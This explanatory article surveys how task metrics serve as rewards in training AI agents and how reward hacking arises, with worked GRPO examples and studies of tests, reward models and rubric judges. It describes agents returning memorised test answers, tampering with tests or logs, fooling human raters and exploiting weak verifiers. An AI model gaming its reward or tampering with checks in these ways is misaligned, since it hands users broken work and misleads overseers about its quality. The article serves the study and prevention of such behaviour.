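# Task metrics as rewards for AI agents, and what goes wrong when the metric is optimised

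## How a score shapes an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program or a person scores the outcome, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers long used the method mainly for games and robots. AI companies now also use it to train language models that write software, solve mathematics problems and operate other programs.

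The score usually stands in for something the developer cannot measure directly. For example, a developer who wants working software may reward an agent for passing a set of tests. Test results usually match whether a program works, but a program can pass without working, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits such a gap between the score and the developer's goal.

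### Policies, rewards and goals

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), uses a thermostat to introduce the basic terms. The state is the current room temperature, and the available actions are turning the heater on or off. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the agent settles on heating the room when it is cold.

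One complete attempt, with all its states and actions, is a trajectory, written τ. The return is the sum of the rewards along it. Chance enters both the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different occasions. Training therefore aims at the average, or expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau)\right], \qquad R(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

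Here $R(\tau)$ is the return, $r_t$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible output, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the simplest setting, the state is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and a single reward arrives at the end with no discounting. A coding agent has longer trajectories because it reads files, runs commands and edits its work in response to the results, but the reward may still be one number for the whole attempt. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains a model to use tools in mathematics by applying a rule-based check to each trajectory.

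The formula does not refer to what the developer wants. The standard theory assumes that a designer can choose rewards so that maximising them amounts to completing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) question that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish intended rewards, which would encourage the intended task, from observed rewards, which are the numbers the agent receives.

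The goal is what the developer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anything measures it. The proxy is the measurable score that stands in for the goal and serves as the reward. For a thermostat, the goal is a comfortable room, and the proxy depends on a sensor reading. If the sensor hangs right above the heater, a policy can hold the reading at 70°F and still earn the maximum return while the rest of the room stays cold.

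### Searching for a high score

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. A developer draws n attempts from a fixed policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. As Lambert points out, the model does not change, so its next attempt will be no better than the first. For a lasting effect, the developer can train the model to imitate the highest-scoring attempts, a method known as rejection sampling.

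Selection alone can still change the output a great deal, even though the policy stays the same. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts exploit a gap in the scoring, and that these always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of 16 attempts will be an exploit if any of the 16 is, which has probability $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. With 64 attempts, the probability is about 96%.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. The algorithm samples attempts, scores them, and estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the expected return. In its basic form the estimate rests on this equation:

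$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The expected return is the sum of the returns of all possible trajectories, each weighted by the trajectory's probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters θ. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of that sum into an average over trajectories, which the developer can estimate by running the model. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the model's choices and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. Each action therefore contributes the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by the trajectory's return.

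The algorithm does not require information about how the environment works or how a test suite produces its result. Its only information about the quality of an attempt is the single number $R(\tau)$.

Gradient estimates from a handful of attempts are noisy. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, typically an average score, from each action's result. The difference is the action's advantage. Subtracting the same amount from every possible action's result leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the actions' probabilities must sum to one. Training then makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

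### One training update by hand

A popular version of this method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of G attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Attempt i, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

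$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates. The verifier, the check that accepts or rejects the work, is a test suite that returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | What the code does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the dates correctly | 1 | +1 |
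| 2 | Returns the answers that the tests expect, without sorting | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Sorts by day before month | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Crashes on an empty list | 0 | −1 |

The mean score is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The passing attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the failing ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. GRPO applies each attempt's advantage to all of its tokens. The second attempt is an accepted error, meaning work that passes the verifier but fails the goal, and it gets the same advantage as the correct solution. Its tokens may even be reinforced more strongly, because the original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each attempt. If the memorised answers take a tenth as many tokens as the real function, each of their tokens gets ten times the weight.

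On a harder task, three honest attempts might fail and only the one with memorised answers pass. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each honest failure gets −0.58. Lambert writes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts get the same score. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division, which would cut the cheating attempt's advantage to +0.75. But most developers would want to keep the extra weight when the lone success on a hard problem is honest, and dropping the division would remove it there too.

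If all four attempts pass by cheating, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the scores on that task do nothing to move the agent back towards honest work. The standard deviation is also zero in this case, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant in its version of GRPO for numerical stability.

GRPO reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high reward, and it can still work well. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, scored by a learned reward model, and accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

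### How far the policy has moved

GRPO also limits each step. It compares a token's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the update favours, the token stops contributing to the update. But small steps add up. A token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each round passes 50% after 22 rounds. Developers therefore also want to measure the total change since training began.

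The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it started as, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt and y runs over all possible outputs. In words: draw outputs from the trained policy, and for each one ask how much more likely it is now than it was at the start. The average of the logarithm of that ratio is the divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows large when the trained policy often produces outputs that the original would almost never have produced.

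Suppose a model initially solves the date task honestly 90% of the time and returns memorised answers 10% of the time, and training changes the split to 50–50. If these are the only two outputs, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the original is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.37. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the common term "KL distance" is imprecise.

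Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so the policy must earn enough extra reward to justify moving:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. According to Lambert, many developers now switch these penalties off in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training on scores from automated checks. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the 10% output had been a better sorting method instead of a cheat, the penalty for the same shift would still have been 0.51.

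### The boat race

This failure predates language-model agents. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability.

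The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. OpenAI concluded more generally that developers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

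Google DeepMind (2020) explained the CoastRunners case as a problem of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means adding reward when some quantity rises, such as distance along the course, and subtracting the same amount when it falls. A boat that circles back to its starting point then earns no net reward for the lap. CoastRunners gave points for each target and never took them back.

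The layout of the game mattered too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, argues that without the lagoon, or with slightly different targets, the agent would probably not have learned to circle for ever. A designer who reads only the scoring rule can miss the problem, which appears when items that give points also reappear where a boat can turn.

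Even careful developers sometimes have to use a proxy as the score. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player has done this, but agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing if only success were rewarded. Developers commonly use the game's score instead, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

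Human feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's post suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the circling. But when researchers trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of video clips, it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on screen. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

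### Hacking, tampering and lack of skill

Reward hacking is raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. Skalse and colleagues formally defined a hackable reward in 2022. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward, which call for a different scoring rule, from gaps in the environment, which call for bug fixes or tighter constraints. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy. OpenAI could have fixed the boat race either way, by rewarding progress or by stopping the targets from reappearing.

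*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training, and uses "specification gaming" for similar behaviour after release. Other authors treat the two terms as synonyms.

Tampering is a narrower idea. Everitt and colleagues use "reward process" for everything that produces the score: the program that computes it, the mechanism that collects the program's inputs and, in some systems, the way users correct it. An agent tampers when it improperly influences this process. Returning memorised answers to the date tests is not tampering, because the tests still run as written. Rewriting the test suite so that it always reports success would be tampering with the reward function. Forging a log file that an intact scoring program reads would be tampering with the function's inputs. One of their examples uses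 a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game, which lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

A more accurate scoring rule helps against an agent that exploits gaps in the old rule, but not against one that can overwrite the result. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to cause an event only if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. Denying a coding agent write access to its tests therefore removes its incentive to tamper by editing them.

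There is evidence that language models generalise to tampering with their reward, but it comes from an artificial setting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained models on a curriculum of simpler exploits. Some then tampered with their reward in new environments, at rates below 1%. Neither retraining against the simpler exploits nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behaviour. The review cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

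An agent that tries to sort dates but fails the tests through lack of skill has not hacked the reward. The work is bad by both the proxy and the goal, so the update pushes in the right direction. Cases where poor work passes are more difficult. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with visible tests, then ran held-out tests of uses that the specification already implied. Both weak and strong models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. They scored lower on the held-out tests, and the gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero.

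*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but some of it may reflect limited ability. Weaker models relied more on brittle code that handled one feature at a time, and a programmer of limited ability might write the same code in good faith. The gap shows that the visible score overstated the quality of the work, but not what caused this. A GRPO update would reward the code equally whether it came from reward hacking or limited ability.

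*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in gridworlds (small tile-based environments) with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the tasks, leading models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden objective. Even when an agent appeared to act safely, it might have done so because it had misunderstood the task.

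## Building the reward from tests, learned models or rubrics

A developer who builds a reward begins by stating the goal in words. Suppose an agent must repair an expenses app that lists entries in the wrong order. The goal might be that users see their expenses in date order and that everything else still works. The developer then lists what a computer or a person could observe: how the repaired app behaves on sample data, the code, the log of the agent's commands, and the user's reaction. Each is only partial evidence of whether the agent met the goal. Finally, the developer chooses a scorer that turns the evidence into a number, and decides whether to score only the finished work or also the steps that led to it.

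*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares scorers for coding agents by three properties. Scalability means the score is practical to compute throughout training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the score reflects. Robustness is whether the score stays faithful as the policy learns to exploit it. The team argues that most existing scorers have only two of the three. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but reflect little of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and reflect more of it, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to score every attempt.

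| Scorer | Evidence it uses | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The finished program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Writing tests and an environment to run them in | Behaviour that no test exercises, and how the agent reached the result |
| Answer matching | The final answer | A reference answer for every task | The reasoning, and correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Learned reward model | The whole answer | Many human comparisons | Faults that the raters overlooked |
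| Rubric with a model judge | The answer, one criterion at a time | Writing criteria and running the judge | Faults that no criterion names |
| Step scorer | Each step of the attempt | A judgement for every step | Whether a plausible step leads to a good result |

An agent that must also withstand attacks needs a separate score for security.

### Tests and answer matching

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers of training tasks often take their tests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report bugs ("issues") and publish fixes together with new tests. The agent sees the issue and the faulty code but not the tests. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its fix makes the new tests pass without breaking the old ones, and 0 otherwise.

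Before adding a task to a collection, developers usually check only that the original fix passes the tests and the faulty code fails them. This shows that the reward is attainable, but some correct fixes may still fail. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the SWE-Gym collection. They used two AI models to find suspect tests, then ran alternative fixes to confirm the errors. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One task was to add a warning for people using an outdated input format. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. In one training group, every attempt added a warning but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed, so GRPO reinforced matching the original text.

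The tests also let incorrect fixes pass. On the audited tasks, about 26% of the distinct fixes that passed broke some behaviour that no test covered. The audit did not determine whether another 37% were correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained one agent on 512 audited tasks and another on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs each. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong solutions that had been accepted made no further detectable difference.

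*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found a clear benefit from stricter tests. It compared training on 4,889 tasks with their original tests and with strengthened ones. The agent trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 at step 200, while the other had not exceeded 55.5 by step 350. This may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because *Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests of every task and they did so for only about a quarter of theirs. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks also rely on tests that accept some wrong fixes, so the scores could not show whether the agent had stopped writing such fixes. However, *Arctic-SWE* relied on single training runs.

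Even a complete set of tests checks only the final code, so it cannot show whether the agent worked out a fix or looked it up. The Qwen Team found that its agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of training attempts. These attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

For mathematics, a program can extract the final answer and match it to a reference, but it can be difficult to decide when two answers are the same. A checker that compares text will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a checker that rejected the correct formula f(x) = 2x because the model had put it in a box.

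*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42–65% of correct answers. Depending on configuration, four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten correct answers. Developers can measure such errors before training.

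A model judge can recognise more variants of a correct answer than a rule-based checker can, but it is easier to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends using rules alone where they are precise and complete, and combining them with a model elsewhere. It also found that judges that output a score directly were much harder to exploit than judges that wrote out a verdict.

### Satisfying the constraint and neglecting the request

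Many requests combine requirements that a program can check with others that it cannot. For example, a user might ask a model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. A program can count how often each word appears, but it cannot check whether the explanation is good.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied what happens when answers are scored only on the countable part of a request. They used IFBench, a benchmark that adds countable requirements to ordinary requests. One request required exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and received full credit. Three model judges gave this reply 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement.

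Training on the constraint score made this behaviour more common. The researchers used GRPO to train five small model configurations, with the share of satisfied constraints as the reward. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality, as rated by another model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. In the code example, the original model gave a sound explanation that met the word limit, while the trained model met it with the single word "config". Across answers that passed both before and after training, quality fell by 1.26 points. Answers also became much shorter, probably because a short answer has few chances to break a rule about words.

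Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Given both the request and the constraints, the probability of a response is proportional to the product of two factors:

$$P(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x) \times P(c \mid x, y)$$

Bayes' rule also divides by a term that doesn't affect which response is best, because it is the same for every response. The factor $P(c \mid x, y)$ concerns whether the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The reward leaves out the factor $P(y \mid x)$, which is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. This factor is very low for "Config" as an answer to a request for an explanation.

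When the obvious fix, a bonus for likely responses, was tested on the smallest model, the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, which was worse than with no bonus.

Their correction, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. Call these $\ell_0$ for the answer written under the constraints and $\ell_1$ for the free answer. A new response with average log-probability $\ell$ and constraint score $v$ earns

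$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

and a response inside the range that meets no constraint earns nothing. (If $\ell_0$ happens to exceed $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and responses above $\ell_1$ still earn zero.)

Suppose $\ell_0$ is −1.5 and $\ell_1$ is −0.9. A one-word answer at −5 that meets the constraint earns 1, a full answer at −1.2 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 earns 0. Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect in GRPO. If two of the four attempts in a group earn 1.1 and two earn 1, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for two passes and two failures.

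With CALIF, average constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed level at 4.59. This was less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction from training on the constraint score alone, though some of that larger gain had come from answers like "config". On three other instruction-following benchmarks, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the constraint score alone did so in 14.

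A stronger KL penalty worked less well than CALIF. In the smallest model, a penalty large enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, barely above the original 22.2%, compared with 28.8% for CALIF. Adding a bonus from a larger model judge gave slightly higher quality than CALIF in two models, but constraint satisfaction was lower and the judge had to be run. CALIF doesn't need that judge, but it relies on the original model already answering the request well. It can also give zero reward to a good answer that is more predictable than the reference.

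### Learned reward models

A program can check very little of what matters in advice, essays or conversation. But people can often say which of two answers is better, even when they would struggle to score either one consistently. A reward model is a model trained to predict these judgements. Developers usually start from a language model and change it to output a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

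The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\right)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, each answer has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance is 73%, and with a 2-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable, by minimising a loss equal to the negative logarithm of this probability. When the model scores one answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose that answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other, which leads to a larger correction. The developer can then use the finished model to score any number of new answers without asking people to compare them.

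The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. If the raters saw two harmful answers, the model learned which one they disliked less. The single number also hides disagreement among raters. A 73% preference could mean that most people find one answer slightly better, or that 27% find that answer seriously wrong.

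*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes this as compressing many different qualities into one score, so very different answers can get the same score. Traits that often accompanied approval in the training data, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can then earn reward even when the answer lacks substance. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI model, which is cheaper, but the reward model then learns the AI rater's blind spots.

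*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training agents with learned reward models as a general research programme. Researchers had already used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari games. In the proposal, the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. A user would only need to recognise good results, not demonstrate the task, so an agent could become better than its teacher. For work too complex for a person to judge alone, the paper proposed training assistants on simpler tasks to help with the evaluation. For example, an assistant might summarise the plot of a novel for someone judging an agent that writes fiction. Whether the assistants' errors would accumulate was an open question.

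The proposal assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. The Qwen Team argues that the second assumption no longer holds for coding agents, because they now produce complex programs more easily than anyone can reliably check them. This is plausible for a whole application with a loose specification, but less so for a small bug fix.

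Leike and colleagues also described an early failure in which an Atari agent trained against a frozen reward model earned higher and higher predicted scores while its score in the game collapsed. They suggested collecting new human feedback during training so people could correct the reward model as the agent found weaknesses in it.

Ordinary use also supplies feedback, but it is hard to interpret. The Qwen Team collected conversations between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each user reply. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users mostly went on to their next request. The team trained the policy directly on these labels because it expected a stronger policy to exploit a reward model, though the labels still depended on a model's interpretation of what each user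 meant.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric divides the overall judgement into a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, recorded as $g_k = 1$ or $0$. Positive weights mark things the answer should contain and negative weights mark faults. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

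Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller has three criteria: stating the maximum daily dose (weight 5), saying when to see a doctor (weight 3) and recommending an unsafe combination of drugs (weight −2). An answer that gives the dose, doesn't say when to see a doctor and avoids the unsafe advice earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A developer can see which criteria earned the points, which isn't possible with a single learned score.

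Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested rubric-based rewards in training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with two runs per subject that differed only in the training verifier, the model that applied the rubric. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% in both subjects.

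The researchers wanted to know how much of what the policy had newly learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in A_t \cap B_t} w_k}{\sum_{k \in A_t} w_k}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, newly credited at checkpoint $t$, $B_t$ is the set that the whole panel rejects, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and the whole panel rejects credits with a total weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

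Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. The exploitation rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Answers vary between samples, so some criteria would gain credit from one checkpoint to the next even if the policy had not changed. The rise in the rate under the weak verifier is therefore better evidence than its level that training was teaching the policy to exploit the verifier. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine.

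The researchers also evaluated the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the verifier's reward did not indicate that training should have stopped. The model trained with the strong verifier rose to 0.319 at step 350 and ended at about 0.316.

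The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 false credits, the verifier gave credit although the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

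Some of the credits counted as exploitation in the strong runs may be the panel's mistakes, because the strong verifier matched human experts about as well as the individual panel members did on a separate set of expert-graded medical answers. The weak verifier's accuracy on those answers was only about four points lower, a small gap given how differently the two runs turned out. Each configuration had only one training run.

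Better verification did not fix flaws in the rubrics themselves. The three panel models compared the original medical model with the one trained under the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

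The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Over training, the answers met more of the "presence" criteria and became longer, with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether reweighting the criteria would help. HealthBench has a similar though milder imbalance, with 76% of its weight on presence, so a rising HealthBench score is weaker evidence of better answers than it appears.

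Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that requires no panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it answer, and compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. The resulting score followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. But it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it would probably miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

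A judge's scores also depend on what it can observe. The Qwen Team scored web pages with rubrics averaging 26 criteria. When the judge saw only the source code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the score. The team then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms in a real browser, and gave the judge a record of the results. The policy trained on this score did better on test tasks, and its code length remained stable.

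### Scoring the outcome or the steps

Any of these scorers can be used to score just the finished work, and this is usually enough for short tasks. But success is rare on long tasks. If an agent must get every step right and has a 90% chance on each, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts and a 100-step task about once in 38,000. Nearly every GRPO group then contains only failures, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. In its simulated example, a single success took over 12 million attempts. Even when an attempt succeeds, an outcome reward credits every step equally, including the useless ones.

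A process reward scores the steps. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a process reward model, a judge that looks at each action and what happened next. It adds the average of m such judgements to the outcome score o, so a step earns

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

If both parts run from 0 to 1, a step the judge scores 1 in a failed attempt gets the same reward as a step it scores 0 in a successful one. This helps if the step was good and a later mistake ruined the attempt, but it does harm if the judge was wrong.

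*AttnSR* (2026) ties step rewards more closely to the outcome. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link each part of a text to earlier parts, to estimate which steps contributed to the final response. Those steps then gain or lose reward depending on the final result. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the method raised a small model's success rate from 91.2% to 97.1%. The baseline was already high, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help where success is very rare.

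Scoring steps gives the scorer many more chances to err. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly approves 5% of bad steps will approve at least one in 87% of attempts with 40 bad steps. Independent errors partly cancel over many attempts, but a consistent preference for a certain style does not, and the policy can earn extra reward at every step by using that style. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the typical error is a high score for a step that is plausible but wrong.

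*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies on the scores of process reward models for mathematical reasoning. With one model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while the accuracy of the answers stayed near zero. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The researchers then rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the reasoning, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from style.

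Training with process rewards can also make a policy worse than it was before training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used step scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check, and outcome rewards otherwise. Even in this limited role, a conventional process reward model reduced average accuracy below that of the starting policy. Of the step scorers compared, only the paper's own substantially improved on outcome rewards alone.

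A process reward can also penalise a good solution because it looks strange. Leike and colleagues recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A judge scoring each move by human standards would have marked it down, while an outcome reward would have depended only on the win. They saw it as an advantage of their approach that people need only judge results and the agent works out which actions produced them, a task that a process reward leaves to the scorer.

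Instead of using a step judge, some developers reward habits that good agents tend to show. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a question-answering agent whose reward favoured behaviour such as grounding answers in sources. The agent came to look busy, well sourced and well formatted. By step 1,000 its training score was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help, and the author blamed the structure of the reward.

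## Why a metric that tracks the goal stops tracking it under optimisation

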